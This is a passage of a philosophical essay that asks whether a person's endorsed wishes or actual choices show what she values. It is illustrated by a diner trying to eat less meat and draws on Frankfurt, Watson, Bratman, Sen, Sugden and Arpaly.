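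Sen used vegetarian food as an example. He wrote that a meta-ranking can express which preferences a person would have preferred to have, as when someone wishes she liked vegetarian food more or enjoyed smoking less. He offered a structure rather than a theory, and did not claim that the higher-level preference always wins. But he did point out that watching people's choices reveals at most their lowest-level preferences. An observer has to talk to Ruth to learn her higher-level ones.

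Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, argued this point formally. If people act sometimes on self-centered preferences and sometimes on reasoned ones, several combinations of the two could produce the same choice. But he assumes that a person whose two rankings strictly conflict will choose both options, so someone who chooses only the burger can't strictly prefer the chilli on either ranking. His model therefore excludes cases like Ruth's on Friday, when she reasoned her way to the chilli and ordered the burger anyway.

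"Preferring a preference" can also mean different things. Ji's *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* uses it to mean wanting to behave as if one had the preference. This fits Anna, who would like to order as if she preferred chilli without losing her love of burgers. Sen's example is of someone who wants to change what they like.

On a modest view, Ruth's second-order preference gives her a reason to change her tastes, perhaps by learning to cook a better chilli, but adds nothing to her reasons for ordering chilli on Friday. The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts that people can create desires at will even when they have such a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras he has to sell. After he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them, but he doesn't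 act on his liking because he remembers how he acquired it. Ruth is in a better position because she wants to like chilli out of concern for cows, which doesn't depend on her job.

### What "as judged by themselves" means

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought a related standard into public policy. In *Nudge* (2008), they wrote that the people who design menus, forms and defaults should try to make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". Under this standard, a restaurant manager who hates beef can't justify hiding the burgers solely by their own view of what is good for customers.

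Thaler and Sunstein think people often choose worse than they would with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control, so the standard does not mean "as judged by what they pick". A nudge towards the chilli could meet the standard even if Ruth, left alone, would have ordered the burger.

It is less clear which of her judgments counts. Sunstein addressed this in a 2018 article that separated three kinds of case. In the first, people have clear preferences beforehand and a nudge helps them act on these, as when directions help a driver reach her destination. In the second, people have a self-control problem and a nudge helps them overcome it. In the third, people would be content with whatever the nudge led them to choose, or would come to prefer it because of the nudge. Sunstein accepts that the standard then gives no unique answer. If diners are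 satisfied with the chilli when it is first on the menu and with the burger when the burger is first, the restaurant can't use their satisfaction to decide which to put first.

Ruth stated her aim on Monday and regretted the burger on Saturday, which suggests poor self-control if we assume that Friday's preference was a mistake. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* describes people who alternate between preferences because they identify with several roles or goals. Ruth might identify both with people who care about animals and with colleagues who eat together on Fridays. She would then have two considered points of view, and her regret would come from only one of them.

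Ruth wants to eat less meat because she is worried about cows, and this raises a further problem. Thaler and Sunstein ask whether a nudge makes the chooser better off, but Ruth could sincerely judge that the chilli would be worse for her and that she should order it anyway. Sen called this kind of motive commitment, and distinguished it from sympathy, in which another's suffering makes a person feel worse herself. If Ruth acts from commitment, a nudge towards chilli could serve what she endorses without making her better off by her own judgment. Anna's case is easier because lower cholesterol would make her better off.

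One response is to ask what people would prefer under better conditions. Richard Arneson's "ideally considered preferences" are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with full information and no errors of reasoning. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no easy way to work out what these would be. The economist Robert Sugden rejects the search for them altogether.

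In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2022) examines a version that doesn't need a perfectly rational agent inside each person. On this version, Ruth's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes fitted together as rationality requires. But she could make them fit either by ordering the chilli or by deciding that burgers are fine. Designers of recommender systems face the same ambiguity if they promise to serve what users want on reflection.

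### Watson's objection

All of these accounts give special weight to an attitude Ruth has towards her own desires. Watson asked why a desire should gain any authority by being about another desire. Ruth craves a burger, and she also wants the craving not to move her to eat one. Both are desires, and to add the second, Watson wrote, is "just to increase the number of contenders". The second desire conflicts with the craving, but nothing yet shows that Ruth herself sides against the craving.

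A third-order desire wouldn't settle the matter. Ruth might want to want her concern for cows to win, but if a second-order desire needs support from a third-order one, then the third-order desire needs support from a fourth-order one, and so on. She also can't just stop at the highest-order desire she happens to have, because she may not care about it. Frankfurt's wanton is indifferent to which of his first-order desires wins, and Watson pointed out that a person could be a wanton about her second-order desires too.

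Sometimes the higher desire is the one to get rid of. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagined a person who wants a Porsche, wants not to want such things, and concludes that he ought to drop the second desire because it is spoiling his fun. Likewise, Ruth might realize that she picked up her disgust at her own appetite from a boyfriend who despised fat people. She could reasonably decide that the disgust was the problem and the appetite was fine. (Nomy Arpaly has a related worry about people's considered judgments.)

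Lewis could answer that he is only saying what valuing is, and makes no claim about authority. But someone ordering dinner for Ruth would still need to know why the things she wants to want should take priority over the things she wants.

### Frankfurt's replies

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In his 1971 paper he said that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question remains. Watson thought this was arbitrary. If Ruth can end the regress just by committing herself, she could have committed herself to the chilli in the first place, and second-order desires would be unnecessary.

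In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared deciding to stop reflecting with checking a sum. Someone adds up a column of figures and then adds it up again to be sure. She could go on forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once she is confident that more checking would give the same answer. Ruth can likewise stop reflecting once she is confident that she would go on siding with her concern for cows. She is then wholehearted, meaning that she has no reservations about where she stands, even if she craves burgers as much as ever.

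The comparison with checking a sum explains why people can stop questioning their desires without being arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why they should be right. Repeated checks are evidence that a sum is correct, whereas Ruth's confidence shows only that her attitude is stable, and a prejudice can be stable too. Frankfurt could accept this, since he wanted to know which desires are a person's own, and a prejudice can be her own. But it makes endorsement a weaker guide to what would be good for her.

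Frankfurt later explained wholeheartedness in terms of satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire when she has no interest in changing how things stand with it. Satisfaction is not itself a desire, so it doesn't need a further desire to support it. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) objects that it also matters how the person came to be satisfied. It argues that she isn't free if satisfaction just happens to her, and that Frankfurt's earlier work suggests this too.

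If Ruth spends two years trying to eat less meat, gets tired of failing, and stops minding, she is satisfied only because she has given up. The same goes for meat eaters who explain away their conflict about eating meat for so long that they no longer feel it. If satisfaction were enough to make a desire fully a person's own, these people could make their desire for meat their own just by wearing down their objections to it.

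### Judgments and policies

Watson thought Frankfurt had started with the wrong question. People usually begin by asking what is most worth doing, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. When Ruth reads the menu, she thinks about chilli, burgers and perhaps cows, and seldom about her own desires. For Watson, her values are the considerations that, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead her to judge what is best all things considered. Something else may move her to act. If she wants her concern for cows to determine what she orders, that is because she already thinks the chilli is better.

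This makes the regress much less of a problem. If someone challenges Ruth's judgment, she can defend it with reasons about cows and dinner, without appealing to a higher desire. Watson also has a clear answer about Anna. If she judges that eating fewer burgers is best, it doesn't matter that she is fond of her appetite.

But Watson conceded in 1987 that his account was too simple. A person can wholeheartedly do something she doesn't think best, because it is fun or thrilling. Ruth might cheerfully order the burger while judging the chilli better. She would be akratic, yet it would be odd to tell her that the desire for the burger wasn't really hers. Judging an option best and standing behind it usually go together, but evidence of one is not always evidence of the other.

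Michael Bratman, who described the depressed drinker Sam, looks to plans and policies instead. A policy is a general intention about a recurring kind of situation. Some policies concern how much a person will let a desire count when she decides what to do. For example, Ruth might adopt the policy of not treating "I fancy a burger" as a reason to order one. Bratman thinks such policies have authority because they connect what a person does at different times. Ruth's policy connects Monday's decision with Friday's order and lets her plan around what she will do later. Neither a passing craving nor a passing wish to be a better person does this.

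Bratman also requires that the policy not conflict with her other policies of this sort, which is his version of Frankfurt's satisfaction. His version works better for the case of the exhausted Ruth, because she has stopped minding but hasn't adopted a policy of treating her craving as a good reason to eat meat. His account also allows for people who settle on a policy without deciding whether an animal's suffering outweighs their pleasure.

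A policy can still conflict with what a person prefers when the time comes. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who plans to stream one episode of a show during her coffee break but, after watching it, prefers to watch another. She seems to do better by her own standards if she sticks to the plan, even though she now prefers not to. Bratman suggests considering future regret. If Ruth can foresee on Friday that on Saturday she will be sorry if she orders the burger and glad if she doesn't, she has a reason to keep to her plan.

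### Whether a resolution counts as endorsement

A resolution to eat less meat is good evidence of endorsement on some of these accounts but not on others.

| Account | What must be true of Ruth |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt in 1971 | She wants her desire to eat less meat to be the one that moves her |
| Frankfurt later | She also has no reservations about siding with it |
| Lewis | She would want to desire eating less meat after imagining it fully |
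| Watson | She judges that eating less meat is best |
| Bratman | She has a settled policy about how much her craving counts |

A resolution nearly always meets Frankfurt's original condition, because people make resolutions to help themselves act on one desire rather than another. It can easily fail his later condition, since people often make resolutions precisely because they have doubts. It may also fail Watson's, since Ruth might have resolved to cut down only to keep Anna company. And it may fail Lewis's, since she might resolve to give up burgers for a month while hoping to want them as much as ever.

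Bratman's account fits best, because a resolution is an intention that holds over time and is formed in expectation of a craving. "No meat before Saturday" is too short-lived to be a policy, but "I don't eat meat just because other people are having it" could be one.

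## The view that people value what they choose

Ruth has been saying since spring that she wants to eat less meat, but she has ordered it nearly every Friday since. An old friend might conclude that she values eating burgers more than avoiding them, and that her Monday wishes and Saturday regrets are a poor guide to what matters to her.

The friend only has to think that choices are better evidence of what people value than anything they say, not that Ruth is lying. Some economists have gone further. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Murray Rothbard accepted that desires motivate action but held that we should deduce particular desires only from what people do.

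### What a wish costs

Ruth gives up almost nothing by saying that she wants to eat less meat, and saying it may win her some approval. But when she orders, she has to give something up, such as the burger if she picks the chilli. Her remark therefore shows at most that she has some concern for cows, while her order shows whether that concern outweighed the taste, the price and the company that evening.

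People seem to find it easier to support a change when others will have to make it. *Better off, as judged by themselves* cites a systematic review of attitudes to government measures against unhealthy behavior, which found the most support among people who didn't engage in the behavior themselves. Robert Sugden, the economist who rejects the search for people's ideal preferences, had asked whether people really want nudges towards healthy lifestyles. Sunstein answered that they do, citing evidence from numerous countries. The review's finding weakens that answer, because someone can approve of such nudges in general without wanting them applied to her own meals.

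A remark that is easy to make can still be sincere, though, and a single choice is weaker evidence of what someone values than it seems. According to *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden 2005), people who face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes choose differently about 25% of the time. The friend should therefore give little weight to one burger and much more to a year of eating burgers.

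### A wish that never wins

Ruth's wish could also be real and never change what she orders. People who say they want to eat less meat often mean that they want to, other things being equal. Suppose the burger and the chilli cost the same. Ruth would enjoy the burger more, and would pay up to £5 for the extra enjoyment. She would also pay up to £2 to avoid eating a cow. Overall, she values the burger £3 more than the chilli, so she orders it. She makes similar trade-offs at her other dinners, with the same result.

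| Dinner | Extra enjoyment from the meat | Concern for the cow | Meat is ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger or bean chilli | £5 | £2 | £3 |
| Beef or lentil lasagne | £3 | £2 | £1 |
| Roast beef or nut roast | £8 | £2 | £6 |

Ruth eats meat every time, but she would switch if the meatless dishes tasted as good, so she wants to eat less meat, other things equal. She isn't akratic, because each time she thinks the meat is the better choice overall. She may be sorry about the cow on Saturday, but that doesn't have to mean she wishes she had chosen differently, just as people can be sorry about what a good holiday cost them without wishing they had stayed at home.

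Suppose her colleague Dev would also pay £5 for the extra enjoyment of the burger, but doesn't care about cows. At the current prices, he and Ruth both order the burger. If the restaurant raises its price by £4, Dev still prefers the burger by £1, but Ruth now prefers the chilli by £1 and orders that instead. She cared about cows before the price rise too, but nobody could have told from her orders.

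Even raising the price shows only the combined effect of Ruth's enjoyment and her concern for cows. A third colleague who doesn't care about cows but would pay £3 for the extra enjoyment would switch at the same price. To measure Ruth's concern separately, the restaurant would have to offer her something like a plant burger that tasted the same and see whether she would pay £2 more for it. People's choices show how much a consideration matters to them only when the options differ in that respect and little else.

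The other-things-equal reading fits desires much better than intentions. If Ruth says "I'm going to eat less meat this month" and then eats as much as ever, she hasn't done what she intended, no matter how little she cares about cows. The reading also leaves out people with omnivore's akrasia, who have concluded, without qualification, that eating most animal products is indefensible.

### Hare on judging and doing

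R. M. Hare would have denied that Ruth could reach that conclusion sincerely and order the burger anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument, which runs as follows for Ruth:

1. The function of a judgment such as "I ought to order the chilli" is to guide conduct, so it must entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
2. Only a command to oneself answers that question, in this case "Let me order the chilli."
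3. Anyone who accepts a judgment must accept what it entails, so Ruth accepts the judgment only if she accepts the command.
4. To accept a command to oneself sincerely is to carry it out, provided that the time has come and one is able to.

On Hare's view, Ruth did not sincerely judge that she ought to order the chilli, because she could have ordered it and didn't. He thought her choice logically implied this, rather than merely being strong evidence for it.

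He had two explanations for apparent exceptions. Some people can't do what they judge they ought to do, like Medea, whom he thought powerless against her emotions. Others use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense. If most of Ruth's friends are vegan, "I know I ought to have the chilli" may mean only that they would say she ought to.

People of both kinds surely exist, but they don't seem to account for everyone. Austin's diner takes his second portion of ice cream calmly, and he may well have believed that he shouldn't. The weak point is the fourth step, which Hare called a tautology. Someone who tells herself to put down the spoon and then takes another mouthful seems to have accepted a command and disobeyed it. Hare can insist that she never really accepted it, but then he could accept nothing as evidence of her sincerity except her putting down the spoon.

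Hare also made a milder claim, that the surest way to find out someone's moral principles would be to study what he did, especially when he faced a choice. This is easier to believe, and it can be good advice even if people sometimes act against their principles. Hare's argument for the stronger claim, even if it works, concerns only what Ruth judged as she ordered, so it gives no reason to trust her judgment on Friday over her judgment on Monday or Saturday.

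### What revealed preference theory allows

Economists can avoid this dispute by using revealed preference theory, which, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, makes no reference to motives.

The theory does require consistency. Under its best-known condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, a person who chooses X from a menu that includes Y must never choose Y over X from another menu. If Ruth picks the burger when the only other dish is chilli, she must not pick the chilli when the restaurant adds a chicken pie.

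If her choices from every possible menu meet this condition, a single ranking, perhaps with ties, could have produced them all. An economist who has seen some of her choices and expects her to stay consistent can use that ranking to predict others. The ranking doesn't show that the burger is good for her, or that she ordered it for its taste. Her orders also don't cover her preferences about things she can't order. For example, she might prefer a world in which farms treat cows well to anything on the menu.

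People can also break the condition for good reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor chooses to stay at a friend's house for tea rather than go home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves in a hurry. Similarly, Ruth might prefer the burger to the chilli but switch to the chilli when the menu also lists veal, because the veal makes her think of calves.

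An economist could restore consistency by counting a burger from a menu with veal as a different option from a burger on a menu without it. But this method can make any choices consistent. Sugden imagines a man who takes an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear, and a pear over an apple. These choices become consistent if "the apple when the only alternative is an orange" counts as an option of its own. Sugden finds the redescription unconvincing unless something explains why the fruit's value, from the man's own point of view, depends on the alternatives. Ruth's thought about calves is such an explanation, but sitting near the grill probably isn't.

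### Why the same order can have different motives

Suppose Ruth's choices are perfectly consistent. She may have ordered the burger because she was hungry for it, or because a colleague had booked the restaurant for its burgers and she didn't want to seem ungrateful. Amartya Sen argued that people act on moral rules, social norms and commitments as well as self-interest, so their choices alone don't show which of these motivated them.

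One response is to call any motive a preference, since Ruth wanted to order the burger whether she was hungry or being polite. Silva-Leander points out that if "preference" covers everything that leads people to act, it becomes another word for behavior, and satisfying a person's preferences no longer obviously benefits her. Sen concluded that, because people sometimes act from commitment, economists can tie preference closely to choice or closely to welfare, but not to both.

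Observing more choices can narrow the possible explanations. If Ruth orders the chilli whenever she eats alone, eating with others probably explains the burgers. But she might eat alone on the nights when she is least hungry, in which case hunger could explain them instead. Asking her would help, although the argument that wishes are easy to state was supposed to make asking unnecessary.

### The search for Ruth's true preferences

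Many behavioral economists keep choice as the standard but correct it for mistakes first. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification" in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. When someone's choices are inconsistent, the economist tries to work out what that person would have chosen if nothing had distorted their reasoning. Without such distortions, Ruth might order the chilli.

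Infante and colleagues think this assumes that each person has an inner rational agent, trapped in a shell of human psychology, whose preferences are coherent and don't depend on context. Nobody has explained how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be coherent. The economists take its rationality for granted and use psychology only to explain why people fail to do what it wants.

In one experiment they discuss, Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. The time of day when someone orders is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so some of these choices seem to be mistakes. But the experiment doesn't show whether the mistake was choosing a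 Mars bar in the late afternoon or an apple after lunch.

Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do. It may still be undetermined which is better overall, because nobody has shown that there is a correct way to weigh pleasure against health. If so, SuperReasoner can choose as Joe does without breaking any rule of reasoning, and Joe has no hidden preference for anyone to discover.

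If rationality did require a complete ranking, SuperReasoner could make one up. But an arbitrary preference that an imaginary person invents would hardly count as Joe's.

The argument still allows some corrections. Infante and colleagues accept that paying more than necessary for the same electricity can reasonably be called a mistake, because price gives an independent standard. Choices between cake and fruit, or between burgers and chilli, have no similar standard.

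Beck's version of purification avoids the inner agent, but a more direct reply is that Ruth may already have said what she thinks. If she says the chilli is the better choice as she orders something else, we can find a conflict without imagining an idealized Ruth. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two competing systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. A meat reducer who keeps breaking her resolutions is closer to that drug user than to Joe in the cafeteria. The case against purification is therefore strongest when a person's choices are inconsistent but she has never said that any of them was wrong.

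### Sugden's defense of opportunity

Sugden defends Ruth's opportunity to order whatever she chooses, but he doesn't conclude that her choice is best for her. He writes that on a hot day he might pass a cabinet of cold drinks that are all sweeter than he likes, hesitate, and buy one. If the shop had put the cans on a lower shelf, he might have walked past. His preference for the drink is unstable, and he may know that it is. On reflection, he is still glad to live in an economy where he can act on such preferences as they arise.

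His more difficult case involves another Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. Joe takes more risks when he is unhappy. He buys the ticket for £11 in a bad mood, cheers up, and sells it back for £9. He has lost £2 and has no ticket. In each mood, he would have liked to block the trade he made in the other.

Sugden thinks Joe can stand by both decisions. Joe wanted to buy and bought, then wanted to sell and sold, and he can value having been free to do each. A preference about his own preferences doesn't help him value both freedoms, because if he sides with one mood, he has to disown what he did in the other. Similarly, if Ruth pays for a chilli on Monday and then buys a burger on Friday, she can stand by both purchases, even though she has wasted the price of the chilli.

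This is a good reason for restaurants to go on selling burgers, but it doesn't show whether Ruth cares more about burgers or cows. Sugden proposed his standard for use in public policy, which can often leave people's options open. But someone ordering dinner for Ruth while she is stuck on a train has to pick a dish, and the principle that she should be free to pick her own is little help.

### Regret and lost self-control

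Ruth might not stand by both purchases, since she is sorry every Saturday. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, doubts that many people see themselves this way. He imagines asking Jane, who is overweight and knows what dieticians advise, why she usually takes the cake. She could say that she can't resist it. But she could also say that the pleasure is worth more to her than living to be very old, that experts keep changing their minds, or that she has resolved not to eat cake often but doesn't believe in being obsessive about it. If she still thinks so when she is calm, nobody can claim that eating the cake goes against her own judgment.

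Sugden does accept some cases of failed self-control. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from his dinner guests, who thanked him for it, and Sugden agrees that they wanted this outcome. But his evidence is that they endorsed it once they could no longer see the nuts, so he is relying on endorsement to decide when a choice shouldn't be treated as showing what someone values.

His guess about Jane came from a thought experiment, but he and others later surveyed real people. In *Taking the New Year’s Resolution Test seriously*, Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues (2021) asked 240 UK residents how well they recognized themselves in 32 statements, half favoring self-control and half spontaneity. They scored the answers from 1 to 7, with higher scores favoring self-control. The 24 statements about everyday wishes and regrets averaged 4.17, close to the midpoint of 4. Few participants recognized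 themselves in "After ordering desserts in restaurants, I often feel regret", which averaged 2.71.

The participants were not a representative sample, and the statements were about health and enjoyment. People might find it harder to forgive themselves for eating meat than for eating dessert. Still, the results make it risky to assume that everyone who breaks a resolution wishes somebody had stopped them.

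Grubiak and colleagues also describe a study by Delaney and Lades, in which 142 people reconstructed the previous day and reported the desires they had felt. About 69% of the desires conflicted with a goal. People tried to resist 56% of those conflicting desires, and about 35% of the attempts failed. In roughly 44% of the conflicts, then, they didn't try to resist, which fits the view that people often choose knowingly against their stated goals. But in about 20% of the conflicts they tried and failed, and it is hard to say that those choices simply show what they valued.

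Compulsion is a clearer exception. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug every time, so a ranking based on his choices alone would put the drug first. A defender of the view can exclude cases in which the person couldn't have done otherwise, as Hare did. This wouldn't exclude Ruth's burgers, since she would have ordered the chilli for £100.

### Paying to have fewer options

Some people pay to restrict their own later choices. This is harder to explain away than a wish they merely state, because paying is also a choice. Ruth might pay on Monday to make sure she can't have a burger on Friday, then pay on Friday to get the burger back. Both payments reveal a preference, and the rule "go by what she chooses" doesn't determine which to follow.

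Christian Schubert, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015), objects that Sugden wrongly dismisses self-constraint. Sugden accepts, in a reply also titled *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, that some people want others to hold them to their plans, and that his standard may need amending for such cases, but he thinks they are exceptions. He also notes that companies in a competitive market will tend to sell people both the constraint and the means of escaping it. One company could charge Ruth to block burgers on her phone, and another could charge her to unblock them.

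### What evidence would count against the view

The price example suggests a test. If Ruth really prefers the burger by £3, printing the chilli at the top of the menu shouldn't be enough to make her order it. If it often is enough for people like her, their orders are a poor measure of how much they care about cows. The study Aaltola cites on making vegetarian dishes easier to see is some evidence of this, although some diners may have had only a slight preference for meat, or may not have noticed the other dishes.

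Asking people which dish they judge best just as they order would also test this view. If many sincerely named the meatless dish and then freely ordered meat, Hare would be wrong about them, and the other-things-equal reading wouldn't fit them.

Neither finding would weaken Sugden's view much, because he doesn't claim that choices measure what people care about. He would have more trouble if most meat reducers paid to make meat unavailable to themselves, and kept paying after experiencing being held to their plans, because he could then no longer treat such people as exceptions.

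## The view that neither the wish nor the choice has automatic authority

If Ruth pays to block burgers on Monday and pays to unblock them on Friday, one of the payments is probably a mistake, and it could be Monday's. On Monday she might have had the facts about farms wrong or wanted to please her friend, and her appetite on Friday may have been the more sensible part of her. People who hold the fourth view look at the reasons behind both the wish and the choice, and don't favor the wish just because Ruth thought about it or the choice just because she made it.

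### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

The standard example of a mistaken considered wish comes from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience troubles him. Everyone he knows thinks that helping a slave escape is stealing, and Jim's owner has never harmed Huck. He decides to turn Jim in, feels better at once, and sets off for the shore in a canoe. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. When two men hunting runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't bring himself to tell the truth. He says "white", then despises himself for being weak.

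The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) that Huck's reasons, which concern property and gratitude, all favor turning Jim in. Huck has only a sick feeling against it, and it never occurs to him that nobody can own a person. If Huck values what he endorses, he valued the property rights of Jim's owner and failed by his own standards when he saved Jim. The wish to turn Jim in could be fully his own in Frankfurt's sense, as a prejudice can be, but anyone who wanted Huck to do well would have been foolish to help him act on it.

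Bennett thought that people should check their principles against their sympathies, without giving the sympathies "a blank cheque in advance". His example was the poet Wilfred Owen, an enthusiastic soldier whom the First World War turned into something close to a pacifist. But a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may do wrong if she gives in to her sympathy and keeps the doctor away. Principles also protect people from acting badly on days when they feel mean or depressed.

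For Bennett, sympathy is just a feeling, and Huck does a good deed because his feeling overcomes his judgment. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, thinks Huck is reluctant to betray Jim because he has spent weeks noticing that Jim talks, reasons and worries much as he does. Huck even finds himself apologizing to Jim, which his society would think absurd, but he never concludes that Jim is a person like himself. On her reading, he acts for the reason that makes his act right, without knowing that this reason makes it right. Arpaly calls doing the right thing against one's best judgment "inverse akrasia". Her more ordinary example is a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates.

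In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton doubts that Huck is akratic. When Twain later read the scene on tour, he added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. If Huck can't tell, he has no settled judgment to act against. Holton accepts that people often act akratically and end up doing the right thing, but he thinks they rarely do it for the right reason without any inkling that it is right. Sympathy usually leads people to believe that acting on it is right, much as seeing a thing leads them to believe it is there.

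Even on Holton's reading, Huck's conscience is a bad guide. It would have tormented him whichever way he chose, and Twain thought early training could make a conscience approve of anything.

### Acting rationally against one's best judgment

Huck's act could be admirable and still be irrational, so Arpaly needs a separate argument to show that akrasia can be the more rational course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of Emily, who has always thought it best to get a PhD in chemistry. Whenever Emily reconsiders, she discounts her growing sadness and restlessness and concludes that she should carry on. But her talents don't suit the work, and the students who thrive in the program are very different from her. One day she quits on impulse, still thinking that she ought to stay.

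Quitting conflicts with one of Emily's beliefs but fits many of her other beliefs and desires. Watson gave people's judgments the authority that he denied to second-order desires. Arpaly denies it to both: "An agent's best judgment is just another belief." In a passage that the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, she says that following a best judgment can make someone significantly irrational, while acting against it would make them only trivially so.

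Defenders of the traditional view can reply that Emily still reasons badly, because she ignores her own conclusion about what she has most reason to do. That is a defect in her thinking even if she gets a good result by luck.

Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, tries to keep what is right on both sides. He agrees with the traditional view that akrasia is never rational, but he thinks there are two ways out of it. Consider two versions of the rule that people should intend to do what they judge best:

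- If Emily judges that she ought to stay, then rationality requires her to intend to stay.
- Rationality requires that, if Emily judges that she ought to stay, she intends to stay.

On the first version of the rule, Emily's judgment commits her to staying, however bad the judgment is. On the second, she can also satisfy it by dropping the judgment. Hinchman prefers the second, and argues that someone's failure to commit to a judgment can be a good basis for abandoning it, provided that she fails because she reasonably mistrusts herself and not because of forgetfulness, confusion or perverse rebellion.

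Ruth could try the same reasoning. She keeps ordering burgers, so perhaps she was wrong to think the chilli was better. But doubting her own judgment is convenient if she wants an excuse, and her craving alone is no evidence that she judged badly. She would need another reason to doubt what she thinks on Mondays, such as noticing that she makes these plans only after spending the weekend with a friend who scolds her.

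Arpaly acknowledges that nobody can use her view as advice while deciding, because a person who sees good reason to act against her judgment has already begun to change that judgment. The view is more useful to an onlooker. Emily's sister, for example, could see when Emily could not that Emily would be right to quit.

### Fit and depth in place of rank

An onlooker then needs some way to tell which of Ruth's attitudes matters more. Arpaly looks at how well a desire fits a person's reasons and other concerns, not whether it is a second-order desire or a considered judgment. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) similarly think that praise and blame depend partly on how well the motives behind an act are integrated with the rest of the person.

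How deeply a person cares about something also matters. Arpaly points out that a person can care deeply about something she doesn't endorse, as when Lisa loves Todd while believing that she shouldn't. A desire can also be intense without being deep. A thirsty person may feel her desire for a soda much more strongly than her concern for her friends, and still care more about her friends. So the strength of Ruth's craving at seven on Friday evening doesn't show that burgers matter more to her than cows do.

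Better signs are what she feels over time, what she notices, and how much it takes to stop her from acting on her concern. Arpaly uses the last sign to distinguish Huck from Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, whose diaries record attacks of compassion that he easily overcame. If he had been too tired to resist one and had let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, he would have deserved very little praise.

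These signs can conflict in Ruth's case. She might wince whenever she passes a cattle lorry but still order the burger if it comes with free chips. Arpaly describes someone similar, Mary, who feels guilty about not returning a friend's book but won't go out to the post office because it is freezing. Mary cares about her friend, but not very much. This is close to the idea that Ruth's concern for cows is worth £2 to her, except that Arpaly counts Mary's guilt as evidence of concern even if it never changes what she does. Arpaly also warns against reading too much into behavior. A professor who never stops to chat may value friendship as much as anyone but be busy with an upcoming tenure decision.

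### Two diners who test the view

Tom thinks that eating meat does no harm that matters. His mother has made beef stew, his doctor has told him to eat more iron, and he judges that, all things considered, he should eat the stew. But since spending a summer working on a cattle farm, he hasn't been able to bring himself to eat beef. He could eat it if someone paid him £1,000, so nothing compels him to refuse. He pushes the stew around his plate and calls himself soft.

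If people value what they endorse, Tom values eating the stew and keeps failing to do it. If they value what they choose, he prefers to go without. Arpaly would first ask what stops him. The texture might disgust him, or he might have a reflex about animals with big eyes, and in either case he isn't responding to a moral reason. But perhaps he saw cows panic when the farmer took their calves away, and he remembers this at the table. Offering him beef with the same texture, grown from cells instead of taken from a cow, could help show which it is. If the texture is the problem, he will refuse that too.

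Suppose the cows' suffering is what moves Tom. Whether he deserves praise still depends on whether that suffering matters, because for Arpaly moral concern is concern for what is in fact morally relevant. People will call him squeamish or better than his principles depending on whether they think cows matter. If Holton is right about sympathy, Tom won't stay certain for long that eating meat is harmless.

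Leah's case is the reverse. She has an eating disorder that nobody has noticed. She gives up meat, telling everyone it is for the animals, and then gives up one food after another. She wants, without reservation, for her wish to eat less to override her hunger. She judges that eating less is best and has strict policies for doing so. One night she is so hungry that she eats a burger, and she hates herself for it.

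Leah's wish meets both of Frankfurt's conditions, as well as Watson's and Bratman's. On their accounts, she acted against what she stands behind when she ate the burger. Yet her hunger was the part of her that responded to what she needed. This could happen even if she were healthy, if her flatmates admired thinness and commented on every meal until she took their standard for her own.

Judging Leah's wish by how well it fits her other concerns gives a better answer at first, because the wish conflicts with her running, her studies and Sunday lunch with her grandmother. But an illness can change those concerns. If Leah gives up running, stops visiting her grandmother and comes to admire self-denial for its own sake, her wish will fit nearly everything she still cares about. If fit with her own attitudes were all that mattered, the wish would gain authority as her illness got worse.

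Arpaly can avoid this result because she also asks whether a desire responds to reasons. If Leah's wish were about animals, she would be happy with a large plate of lentil curry. If it were about her health, her doctor could talk her out of it. The curry wouldn't satisfy her and her doctor couldn't change her mind, so her wish isn't responding to the reasons she gives for it. Ruth would happily eat the curry, which is one reason not to treat her wish as a symptom of anything.

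### How regret changes with time

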